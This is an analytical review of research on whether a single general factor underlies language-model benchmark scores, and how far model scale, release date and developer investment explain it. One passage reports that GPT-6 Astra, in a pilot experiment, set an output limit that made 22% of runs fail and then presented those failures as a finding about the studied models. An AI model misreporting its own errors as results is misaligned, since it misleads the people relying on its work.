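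The paper also considers a 2011 challenge from the psychologist Douglas Detterman, issued after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Detterman proposed giving computers a new set of IQ tests at two levels. At the first, programmers could supply data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the second, the computer would have to organise the information itself, using only the algorithms it already had. Ilić and Gignac suggest that modern models have met the second level to some extent, because developers know that they should not train on the benchmarks. But they add that models often generalise poorly and make errors that people easily avoid, and they leave the question open. Krakauer describes them as concluding in favour of achievement, which goes further than the published paper does.

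If the factor reflects achievement, scale could easily produce it by raising scores in each subject separately. A composite of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions had the highest loading in the 12-test battery, 0.96. This is some evidence that the factor does not consist only of stored facts, although a model can also learn standard mathematical methods from worked examples.

Both papers compare model size with biology. Ilić compared the correlation of 0.48 with one of 0.24 between brain size and intelligence in people. This comparison means little, because correlations depend on how widely the sample varies. The largest model in the 2023 sample had 180,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, while healthy adult brains differ in size by a factor of about two. Developers also usually give larger models more computation, so parameter count is not a purely anatomical measure.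 The 2024 paper instead cites research linking animals' cognitive abilities to the density and connectivity of their neurons. It likens the diminishing returns from parameters to the way brains depend on the pattern of connections as well as the number of neurons.

### Larger batteries and newer models

More recent studies, which use harder tests and newer models, also find a dominant first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzed 156 models using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same benchmarks. The researchers compared their factors with those in random data of the same dimensions, a procedure called parallel analysis, and kept the only one that was larger than chance would produce. This factor explains the 75% of variance mentioned earlier. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 on Humanity's Last Exam,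 a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The paper did not examine model size or release date.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the same site, in which 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation was 0.79. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require several steps with tools, and these correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other.

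The pattern also extends beyond exam questions. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance in creativity scores across 83 models and six domains. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance in the WILD data set, although parallel analysis allowed up to three factors. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that 131 of 133 benchmarks correlate positively with the first component. The most advanced models score highest on that component, and small or older models score lowest.

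The table compares the six analyses for which an average correlation is available or can be worked out from the loadings.

| Study | Models and tests | Method | Average correlation | Share of variance in first factor | Reported link with size or date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tests | Factor analysis, three factors | 0.56 | 33% | 0.70 with log parameters |
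| Ilić | 1,232 models, 22 tests | Factor analysis | 0.84 | 85% | 0.48 with parameters |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Factor analysis with an added narrower factor | 0.73 | 66% | 0.54 with parameters |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 tests | Factor analysis | 0.75 (from loadings) | 75% | None |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | Principal components | 0.82 | 90% | Rises with release date |
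| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 tests | Factor analysis, three factors | 0.79 | 74.5% of common variance | R² of 0.505 with release date |

### Why the shares are not comparable

The share of variance that the first component or factor explains in Zhu's data depends on the method. The first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the total variance in the twelve benchmarks. In the factor analysis, the first of three factors accounts for 74.5% of the common variance, the variance that the benchmarks share. This share of the common variance rises to 90.2% with one row per base model, and to 94.5% with ranks instead of raw scores. If Zhu had extracted only one factor, it would have accounted for 100% of the common variance by definition.

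Researchers sometimes confuse total and common variance. Kearns describes the 33% for Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor as a share of common variance, but it must be a share of total variance, because the three factors' shares add up to 82% rather than 100%. The average correlation between tests avoids this problem because it does not depend on how many factors the researcher extracts. The average correlations corresponding to the 33% and the 85% in the table are 0.56 and 0.84, which are closer together.

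Even where parallel analysis finds a single factor and that factor explains a high share of the variance, the remaining variance may contain a little usable information. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of the four work-related benchmarks from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance in unseen scores, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors did better than the average with linear prediction methods but worse with decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall.

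The choice of tests also has a large effect. Ilić and Gignac's three composites of knowledge questions correlated with each other at 0.98 to 0.99, so including all three adds pairs of nearly identical tests. Burnell and colleagues' tasks differed much more in content and format, which probably explains part of their lower average correlation. For example, measures of next-word prediction barely correlated with some of the reasoning tasks.

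Tests that are too easy or too hard for many of the models can weaken correlations. In the 591-model sample, half the models scored above 82% on HellaSwag, but the median on elementary mathematics questions was 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. HellaSwag scores rise mostly among weak models, and the mathematics scores mostly among strong ones. The two tests correlate at 0.45, while HellaSwag correlates at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which tests how well models resolve ambiguous sentences and also had a high median score. Ilić dropped tests with scores near the level of guessing, which removed some of this distortion and probably raised the average correlation.

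The range of models also affects how much variance the first component explains. Krakauer divided models by release date and compared their scores on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer attributes the decline to the arrival of models specialised in reasoning. However, the groups are very small. Four models can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. The decline could also have occurred because all the later models scored near the maximum on easy benchmarks.

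Comparisons with human intelligence have a further problem, which is that human scores are noisier. A person may be tired or distracted, and human tests have fewer questions. Ilić and Gignac give a median reliability of 0.97 for their tests and estimate about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice for the subtests of a standard human battery, the Wechsler scales. Reliability here is the proportion of variance in scores that is not measurement error. The usual correction for such error is

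corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Correcting for measurement error raises the average human correlation from between 0.45 and 0.50 to between 0.56 and 0.67, but it raises the AI figure only from 0.73 to 0.75. Part of the remaining gap could come from content, since the AI tests were all verbal or mathematical. The verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, and the same correction raises this to between 0.69 and 0.80. Using the higher reliability of 0.88 from the test's manual, the corrected range is 0.63 to 0.68. Measurement error and the choice of tests could therefore explain much or all of the apparent difference in strength between the AI and human factors.

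### Interpreting the correlation with size

Based on the squared correlation, a linear relationship with parameter count accounts for 23% of the general factor's variance in the 2023 leaderboard sample and 29% in the 2024 one. If size raised each test score in proportion to the test's loading, adjusting the 2024 scores for parameter count would lower the average correlation between tests only from 0.73 to about 0.66. Size therefore looks like a minor cause of the general factor, but this conclusion depends on parameter count being a good measure of scale.

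Ilić's paper mentions no logarithm, so the correlation of 0.48 presumably uses the raw number of parameters, which can hide much of a relationship with log scale. If log parameter count follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (in natural logarithms), its correlation with the raw count is

σ / √(exp(σ²) − 1)

The models in that sample had a mean of 16.65 billion parameters and a standard deviation of 19.3 billion, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.92. By the formula, a factor that depended solely on log parameter count would then correlate at only 0.80 with the raw count.

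Parameter count also leaves out how much text each model was trained on. If parameters and tokens vary independently and by equal amounts on a logarithmic scale, log parameter count correlates at 0.71 with log training compute. If compute completely determined the factor, the factor would then correlate at 0.71 × 0.80, or 0.56, with raw parameter count. The observed 0.48 is 85% of that, so compute could account for about 73% of the factor's variance instead of 23%. The assumptions are illustrative, but the calculation shows that a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a large effect of scale, like the one Ruan and colleagues found within model families.

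There is less of this uncertainty for the sample of 29 models from 2023. Known token counts range from 180 billion to 400 billion, which is narrow compared with the range of parameter counts, so log parameter count is a close proxy for log compute in the models with known token counts. The correlations between the three factors were 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. Controlling for log parameter count with the partial correlation formula reduces them to 0.25, 0.14 and −0.04. Scale could account for most of what the three factors have in common, but with so few models, even the largest partial correlation, 0.25, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.57.

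A correlation with size can also exaggerate the effect of scale if larger models tend to have better training data and more extensive fine-tuning. Ilić and Gignac could not separate these influences because they lacked information on training data and fine-tuning for enough models.

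## Studies that adjust for model size or release date

Correlating the general factor with parameter count shows whether larger models tend to score higher on it, but not how strongly benchmarks would correlate among models of equal size. The second question bears more directly on whether scale produces the factor. To answer it, researchers have to remove the effect of size, or of a proxy for size, from the benchmark scores. Two studies have done this with parameter counts and one with release dates. Benchmarks still correlate after these adjustments, but parameter count and release date are both rough measures of scale, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining correlation is unrelated to scale.

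### Adjusting for parameter count

Kearns's master's thesis at Oxford uses the 4,395 models with complete results on the second Open LLM Leaderboard. It covers 19 multiple-choice subtasks of a single benchmark, BBH. In one subtask, models identify which of two sentences is sarcastic. In others, they work out where objects end up after a series of swaps or what shape a piece of drawing code produces.

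The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two subtasks that involve looking up the attributes of listed objects. The lowest, 0.11, was between a subtask that involves judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and Web of Lies, which involves working out who is telling the truth in a chain of accusations.

Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to each subtask, predicting a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count. The curves explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, with the lowest figure for Web of Lies and the highest for a subtask about humorous misspellings of film and band names. Subtracting the predicted scores lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negatively correlated. The first principal component's share of the total variance across the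 19 subtasks fell from about 62% to 49% (its eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34).

These figures make the effect of size look smaller than it is. The average correlation fell by a quarter, but size accounts for about half of the covariance between subtasks. If parameter count explains the same share of variance, R², in every subtask, the partial correlation formula gives

adjusted correlation = (0.64 − R²) / (1 − R²)

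An adjusted correlation of 0.48 requires an R² of 0.31, near the middle of the range Kearns found. Size then accounts for 0.31 of the original correlation of 0.64, or 48%. The adjusted correlation is 0.48, rather than the remaining 0.33, because the adjustment also shrinks the variance of each subtask.

### What a rough measure of scale leaves behind

Adjusting for parameter count removes only part of the effect of scale, because parameter count omits the amount of training text. The half of the covariance that remains could therefore still be due to scale.

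Suppose that true scale correlates at 0.8 with every subtask and that the subtasks have nothing else in common. Every pair then correlates at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, the average that Kearns found. Suppose also that log parameter count correlates at 0.71 with true scale, as in the earlier calculation for Ilić's sample. Parameter count then correlates at 0.57 with each subtask and explains 32% of its variance. Adjusting for it leaves a correlation of

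(0.64 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.47

This nearly matches the figure in the thesis, even though scale produces all of the correlation in the example. The result depends heavily on how well parameter count tracks true scale.

| Correlation of log parameter count with true scale | Variance it explains in each subtask | Correlation left after adjusting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 64% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 52% | 0.25 |
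| 0.80 | 41% | 0.39 |
| 0.71 | 32% | 0.47 |
| 0.60 | 23% | 0.53 |

The average of 0.48 is therefore consistent with two explanations. If parameter count measures scale perfectly, something else causes half of the covariance. But if parameter count correlates at about 0.7 with true scale, scale could cause all of it.

Token counts could help decide between these explanations. If the logarithm of token count varied half as much as that of parameter count among these models, and the two were unrelated, parameter count would correlate at 0.89 with training compute. Compute alone would then produce an adjusted correlation of only 0.26, so something else would have to contribute to the observed 0.48. Many developers of open models publish their token counts, so a researcher could add them to the analysis, at least for the base models from which the other entries derive.

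The results do contradict the simplest version of the pure scale account, in which scale is all that the subtasks share. If that version were true, adjusting for an imperfect measure of scale would leave every correlation positive, but some became negative. One factor should also have been enough, but parallel analysis suggested five before the adjustment and six after it. Scale could still explain what all 19 subtasks have in common, but narrower skills or differences in the shapes of the curves must explain the rest.

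### The structured capabilities model

Kearns makes a stronger claim, that the general factor in earlier studies is an "illusory proxy for scale". The evidence comes from a comparison of four factor models, each with five factors. In an ordinary factor model, the factors explain the scores and nothing explains the factors. Kearns's structured capabilities model adds a second equation, so that size influences the factors:

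scores = loadings × capabilities + errors

capabilities = effects of size × log parameter count + remainder

The model also uses transformed scores, to allow for the S-shaped relationship between ability and performance. If *c* is the score expected from guessing, the transformed score is, up to a change of units,

log[(score − *c*) / (1 − score)]

Kearns tried each of these changes separately and together. In the table, RMSEA measures misfit. Lower values are better, and 0.10 is a common upper limit.

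| Scores | Size in the model? | Shares of common variance in the largest factors | RMSEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Raw | Yes | Not given | 0.089 |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

The dominant factor splits with the transformation, before the model accounts for size. In the first row, one factor has 72% of the common variance. The third row, which uses no information about size, has almost the same split as the last row, with two large factors and a smaller one. The argument that the dominant factor is illusory relies on comparing the first row with the last, but that comparison is not evidence that the factor was a stand-in for parameter count.

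The transformation may have distorted the factors, because it stretches differences between scores near the guessing level. On a subtask with two options, a rise from 51% to 55% adds 1.7 to the transformed score, while a rise from 80% to 84% adds only 0.35. Most subtasks have 250 questions, so a guessing model's score will often be at least three percentage points away from 50% by luck. The transformation magnifies these deviations into large differences between weak models. It is also undefined for scores at or below the guessing level, and Kearns doesn't explain how the analysis treated them.

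The split also depends on rotation. When an analysis has several factors, many sets of factors fit the data equally well, and researchers choose among them by a rule called a rotation. Some rotations keep the factors uncorrelated, and others let them correlate. Kearns does not name the rotation, but the factors were probably free to correlate, because that is the default in lavaan, the software used for the thesis, and Kearns's count of the quantities to estimate includes covariances between factors.

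Correlated factors can reflect a strong general factor even when none of them dominates. Suppose a battery has two groups of tests, each test has a loading of 0.8 on its own group's factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.8. Each factor accounts for half of the common variance. Yet tests from different groups still correlate at 0.51, compared with 0.64 within a group, and a general factor underlying both accounts for 80% of the common variance. A split of 41%, 36% and 14% therefore doesn't rule out a strong general factor. Kearns doesn't report the correlations between the factors, but the factor scores share 38%, 55% and 42% of their variance with parameter count. If size were the only thing the three factors had in common, they would correlate at about 0.4 to 0.5.

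Those shares also show that the structured model does not remove the effect of size. It replaces one factor related to size with three capabilities that mediate the effect of size on the scores, so the capabilities should correlate with size.

The original dominant factor shared 47% of its variance with log parameter count, slightly more than the second factor's 42%. Even a factor identical to true scale could have a share about this low. If parameter count correlated at 0.71 with true scale, such a factor would share 50% of its variance with parameter count. As with the adjusted correlations, the data fit both a factor that is nothing but scale and one that is only partly related to it.

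Two further results in the thesis sometimes support the model better than they support the claim about the general factor. Adding size to the model of transformed scores improved AIC and BIC, two criteria that balance fit against complexity, by about 3,300 points each, but made RMSEA worse. Size only has to help predict the scores for the criteria to improve, and it plainly does. None of the four models includes a general factor above the five factors, so the comparison does not test a model with a general factor and size against one with size alone.

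Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one subtask at a time, fitting each method to the lowest 80% of scores on it and predicting the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with the structured model's capabilities, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with parameter count alone. The gap between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. The much larger error for parameter count is more informative, because it shows that scores on other subtasks contain a lot of information about a model that its parameter count does not. Some of that information could reflect how much text the model was trained on.

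### General and benchmark-specific effects of size

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed 4,287 models from the same leaderboard but reached a different view of the general factor. They used all six of its benchmarks and worked with about 88 million answers to individual questions. Their preferred description of the data is a bifactor model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on a general ability and on one ability specific to the benchmark:

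log-odds of a correct answer = *a* × general ability + *b* × specific ability − difficulty

Each question has its own *a*, *b* and difficulty. The specific abilities are uncorrelated with general ability and with each other, so each one represents what the questions in one benchmark share beyond general ability.

Hardy and colleagues compared the bifactor model with five others on repeated random samples of questions. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, a model with six unrelated abilities scored 0.34, a model with only a general ability scored 0.76, and the bifactor model scored 0.84. They then shuffled the questions randomly among the benchmarks and refitted the models. The bifactor model still scored 0.80, so a little under half of its advantage over the general-ability model came from its flexibility, which improves the fit even when the groupings are meaningless.

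This analysis finds a strong general factor, but its bifactor model favours that result because it assigns as much shared variance as it can to the general factor. Hardy and colleagues note that such models are known to exaggerate general factors in human data. Kearns's model divides the shared variance among five factors. This difference between the models explains the two studies' opposite descriptions of the same leaderboard at least as much as anything in the scores does.

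To measure the effect of size, Hardy and colleagues added a latent regression, a second equation for each of the seven abilities:

ability = slope × log₁₀(parameters) + effects of model type and contributor + remainder

Contributors are the accounts that submitted the models. The software estimates both equations together, directly from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In an ordinary regression on benchmark scores, size would appear to have less effect on a benchmark that poorly measures the ability it targets.

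The table gives the slope for each ability. The ability scales are standardised, so a slope of 1 means a tenfold increase in parameters goes with a rise of roughly one standard deviation. Reliability is the squared slope divided by the sum of the squared slope and the slope's variance across samples of questions, so it is low for most slopes near zero.

| Ability | Slope | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
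| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BBH (varied puzzles) | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

In their discussion, Hardy and colleagues describe the MuSR slope as small but significantly negative, which conflicts with their table. The table's value is so close to zero that we can conclude little from its sign.

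These slopes allow a version of the proportionality test. If size acts only through general ability, all six specific slopes should be zero. Five are close to zero, but larger models do better on MMLU-Pro than their general ability predicts. A likely reason is that models with more parameters can store more facts. Hardy and colleagues also conclude that scale improves knowledge beyond what general ability explains.

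The MMLU-Pro slope, which is the exception, is less certain than the slope for general ability. A reliability of 0.57 means that it varied between samples of questions with a standard deviation of about 0.45, almost as large as the slope. The specific ability was also hard to measure. In the bifactor model without the regression, its scores had a median reliability of 0.29, compared with 0.85 for general ability.

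The five slopes near zero are better evidence than a test using loadings from unadjusted scores. In a latent regression, the same loadings have to fit differences both between large and small models and among models of the same size. The slopes therefore suggest that benchmark scores rise together with size in much the same pattern as they vary together among models of equal size. A single ability that depends partly on size would produce that result.

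The specific slopes could be near zero even without a general ability, because models with the same number of parameters differ in how much text they were trained on. Suppose training compute improves each skill separately, whether the extra compute comes from more parameters or more tokens. Among models of equal size, differences in token counts would then make benchmark scores vary together, in the same pattern that differences in size produce.

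### The 40% figure

Hardy and colleagues also report that about 40% of the variance in scores is linked to model size. This figure comes from a separate analysis in the paper's appendix and does not measure how much of the general factor is due to scale. In that analysis, the effect of size can differ between benchmarks, architectures, contributors and types of model. The average effect of size explains 13.5% of the variance in scores, or 26% after setting aside differences in benchmark difficulty.

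The 40% figure also counts variation in the effect of size. If *x* is the logarithm of the parameter count in billions, the size-linked variance is

(average slope)² × Var(*x*) + (Var(*x*) + mean(*x*)²) × variance of slopes

The term with mean(*x*)² depends on the unit chosen for size, which is arbitrary. The term would be zero if the analysis measured each model's size relative to the average, and its variance would then count as differences between contexts in the scores of average-sized models. By a rough calculation from the published variance components, about 9 of the 40 percentage points come from the average effect of size, 8 from variation in that effect as size departs from the average, and 23, more than half, from the mean(*x*)² term.

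For comparisons between models, 26% is the more useful number, and the slope of 1.05 for general ability gives a similar estimate. The same components imply that log₁₀ parameter count had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Size therefore adds (1.05 × 0.5)², or 0.28, to a variance in general ability that is otherwise about 1, so it accounts for a little over a fifth of the total.

This share depends on the spread of model sizes in the sample as well as on the effect of size. A standard deviation of 0.5 means that a typical model's size differs from the average by a factor of only about three. In a collection with twice that spread, the same slope would account for about half of the variance in general ability. The share due to scale would be larger still if parameter count is only a rough measure of true scale.

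### Adjusting for release date

Neither study provides much evidence about current models. The leaderboard included only models with public weights, and it closed in March 2025, when its operators judged that its tests no longer covered the reasoning and tool use of newer models. Leading developers seldom disclose the parameter counts or training compute of their best models, but they do announce the release dates.

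Krakauer adjusted for release date in an analysis of 19 models from several developers, using scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line to scores against release date, then analyzed how far each model scored above or below the line. Scores rose most slowly on MMLU, by 9 points a year, and fastest on MATH, by 34. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. The adjustment reduced the share of variance explained by the first component from 90% to 77% and the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71. All ten adjusted correlations were positive.

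The average correlation of 0.82 looks too low, and it is also the average that Krakauer reports for a different set of eight benchmarks. If five benchmarks have nearly equal loadings and their first component captures 90% of the variance, their average correlation must be about 0.87. The results for release date also support the higher value. If adjusting for date lowered the average from 0.82 to 0.71, date would have to explain about 38% of the variance in a typical benchmark, which is less than it explains in any of the five. A fall from 0.87 requires about 57%, which is well within the reported range.

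On these figures, release date accounts for about 65% of the original covariance (0.57 of 0.87). The adjusted correlation is imprecise because there are only 19 models. A single adjusted correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.36 to 0.88.

Adjusting for release date does not isolate the effect of scale. Over this period developers used more compute, but they also improved their training text, model designs and methods of further training, and a date trend removes the effects of all of these. It also leaves in differences in scale between models of similar age. Llama 2 70B Chat, released in July 2023, has the lowest general score of the 19, while GPT-4, released four months earlier, scores more than halfway up the range. Scale could therefore still explain much of the remaining 77%. Some of it may also come from fitting straight lines to scores that level off near the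 top of a benchmark, which leaves similar errors in several benchmarks.

Zhu's data from July 2026 allow a rough estimate for newer models. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and release date explained about half of the variance in the general factor. If release date affects each benchmark in proportion to its loading on that factor, it would account for about half of the covariance between benchmarks, somewhat less than among Krakauer's 19 models. Adjusting for it would lower the average correlation to about 0.65.

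### Correlations after removing the first component

Krakauer also removed the first principal component from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that the general factor had been masking trade-offs between narrower abilities, but almost any data with a similar first component would give the same average.

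The component's weights on the five benchmarks were nearly equal, between 0.44 and 0.46. Removing a component with exactly equal weights amounts to subtracting each model's average standardised score from its five scores. The five remainders for each model then add up to zero. The variance of their sum must also be zero, so if each remainder has variance *v* and the average covariance between two of them is *k*,

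5*v* + 20*k* = 0

and *k* = −*v*/4. The average correlation is therefore −0.25, whatever abilities the models have. With four benchmarks it would be −0.33. The rule that no correlation should remain after adjusting for a general factor applies to factor analysis. A principal component also includes some of each test's own variance, so removing it creates negative correlations.

Departures from −0.25 are informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59 after the removal, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. The scores adjusted for release date have a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.47 for the same three pairs. Hard science and mathematics may well share one narrower factor, and routine arithmetic and programming another. Any such factors are small, because the first component leaves only 10% of the variance in the unadjusted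 scores unexplained.

### The reported decline in late 2024

The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a rise and fall of the general factor. The fall is the drop in the first component's share from 92% to 64% described earlier. Krakauer acknowledges that the four models in the latest group are too few to confirm a second factor. The evidence for the rise is even weaker, since the earliest group contains three models.

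The average correlation between benchmarks in the latest group was 0.43. For four models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.43 runs from about −0.91 to 0.98, so these data are compatible with no decline.

Range restriction could also produce the decline. The average correlation was 0.90 in the group where the first component was strongest. It would fall to 0.43 if the later models' spread in general ability were about 3.5 times smaller and their benchmark-specific variation were unchanged. Benchmark ceilings make a narrower spread likely. Krakauer's fitted curve for the best MMLU scores levels off at 94%, and the paper treats benchmarks as saturated once leading models pass 90%.

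Krakauer's cumulative analysis shows a less dramatic change. It starts with the oldest models and recalculates the first component as each newer one is added. The component's share of the variance peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%. A test for a change in the sequence gives a *p*-value of 0.004, but each step uses the same models as the one before, plus one more, and Krakauer cautions that the test doesn't distinguish a gradual trend from a change in structure. A stronger test would need many more recent models and benchmarks hard enough to separate them.

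## Developers' choices and shared training data

Besides buying compute, a developer with a large budget can license textbooks, pay mathematicians to write problems, and build practice environments for programming and office work, all for the same model. The model's scores then rise on benchmarks in all these areas, even if what it learns from one project doesn't help with the others. A general factor could therefore reflect how much developers spend rather than an ability the benchmarks share.

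### How broad investment produces a general factor

Suppose that a developer's spending on each skill depends mostly on its total budget and partly on how much it favours that skill. If the total budget accounts for 80% of the variance in spending on each skill, spending on any two skills correlates at 0.8. If each benchmark score correlates at 0.9 with spending on its own skill, any two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. A single factor with a loading of about 0.8 on every benchmark reproduces these correlations exactly, even though the skills are linked only by the developer's total budget.

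Krakauer suggests overlapping training text as one cause, but its effect is less direct. Correlations between benchmarks come from differences between models, so text that all models learned from equally cannot produce them. Shared text can contribute when models differ in how much of it they have seen, or in how well their developers filtered it. Because web pages mix subjects, a model trained on more or better web text improves in several subjects at once. A physics forum, for example, contains algebra, code and ordinary explanation.

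Training towards published benchmarks affects the correlation between scores only when developers differ in how they do it. If all developers prepared their models equally well for MMLU and GSM8K, scores on both would rise without becoming more correlated. Preparation adds correlation when some developers prepare for all the famous benchmarks and others for none, and reduces it when one developer concentrates on mathematics and another on programming.

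### Epoch AI's component analysis

Epoch AI examined the scores behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component captured about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The twelve benchmarks with the largest weights include tests of science, competition mathematics, programming and games, yet their weights ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30.

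Half is well below the 75% to 90% in several of the earlier analyses, perhaps because these benchmarks are more varied. The figure also depends on how Epoch AI filled in missing scores. It estimated each one from the five most similar models, which assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on the others. This could strengthen the first component. It could also increase the differences between developers, since a model's closest matches often come from the same company.

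A second component was on the borderline of what random data would produce. It had large positive weights on tests of operating a computer, doing simulated office work and running a factory in the game *Factorio*, and negative weights on two tests of visual understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's series of models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" after a colleague of the analyst pointed out the link to Claude. The analyst had first interpreted it as skill at multi-step tasks combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

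Claudiness doesn't look like an effect of scale. GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini are both among the five lowest-scoring models, and the five highest are Claude models released over about a year. The component separates models by developer, and it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on programming and multi-step tasks.

### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which developers can only raise a single ability behind every task, and a "contingent" world, in which they have to invest in each ability separately. AlphaGo is an example of the contingent world because it played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models are an example of the deep world because they learned to predict fairly unselected web text and then outperformed systems built for individual language tasks.

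Benchmark scores look alike in the two worlds because a table of scores records how models differ but not why. In the spending example, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.65. A single ability with a loading of about 0.8 on each benchmark would produce the same correlations. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not distinguish the two worlds, because developers would also have paid for the skills they test.

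Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. But a general ability can exist alongside narrower ones, so many deep worlds would also produce a small second component like Claudiness. Epoch AI puts more weight on how much money developers spend on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy so much of it if training in one field improved all the others. However, Epoch AI acknowledges that training in these environments might transfer very well.

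Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual benchmark that they haven't seen and that measures a skill no developer has targeted. Scores on it should correlate with the general component in the deep world, but not in a purely contingent one. However, it is difficult to know what models have seen. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract attention, so a collection of well-known unusual benchmarks might make the correlation look weaker than it is.

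A positive result would also need careful interpretation. Models trained with more compute have usually seen more text on obscure subjects, so their scores on an unusual benchmark could rise with scale even if there were no general ability. Comparing models of similar scale would be more informative.

If the contingent explanation is right, Epoch AI expects models to keep improving in all areas for as long as developers can afford the data and compute. Developers would get little help from generalisation and would have to pay for gains on each benchmark separately.

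### Developer profiles in newer models

The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models has lasted into 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

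In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar profile in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It came first overall on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks but was weak at software engineering. They had chosen eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, in which they expected frontier models to be most valuable. Developers also have most reason to invest in these fields, so a strong general factor on such a benchmark would not distinguish between the two explanations.

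Epoch AI's staff have also tested models on tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than at tasks that involve judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, and presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. Hong and her colleagues suggest that high benchmark scores can overstate practical ability, partly because developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmark.

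In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the next versions of both models along with four others. None of the six, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for employees. This result is compatible with a strong general factor, because the factor describes how models differ from one another, not whether any meets a fixed standard.

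### Compute and developers across 809 models

Comparing two companies can't show how much of the variation among models in general comes from their developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They collected the numbers of training tokens by hand, calculated compute as 6ND, and fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro:

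log[*s* / (1 − *s*)] = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here *s* is the score after correction for guessing, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The period effect is the average improvement over time at a given level of compute, which Mertens and colleagues attribute to shared technical progress. The developer effect is the "secret sauce" of the title. Ten major developers each have their own effect, and the rest are divided into groups that each share one. The remainder is whatever distinguishes a model from others by the same developer at the same time and scale.

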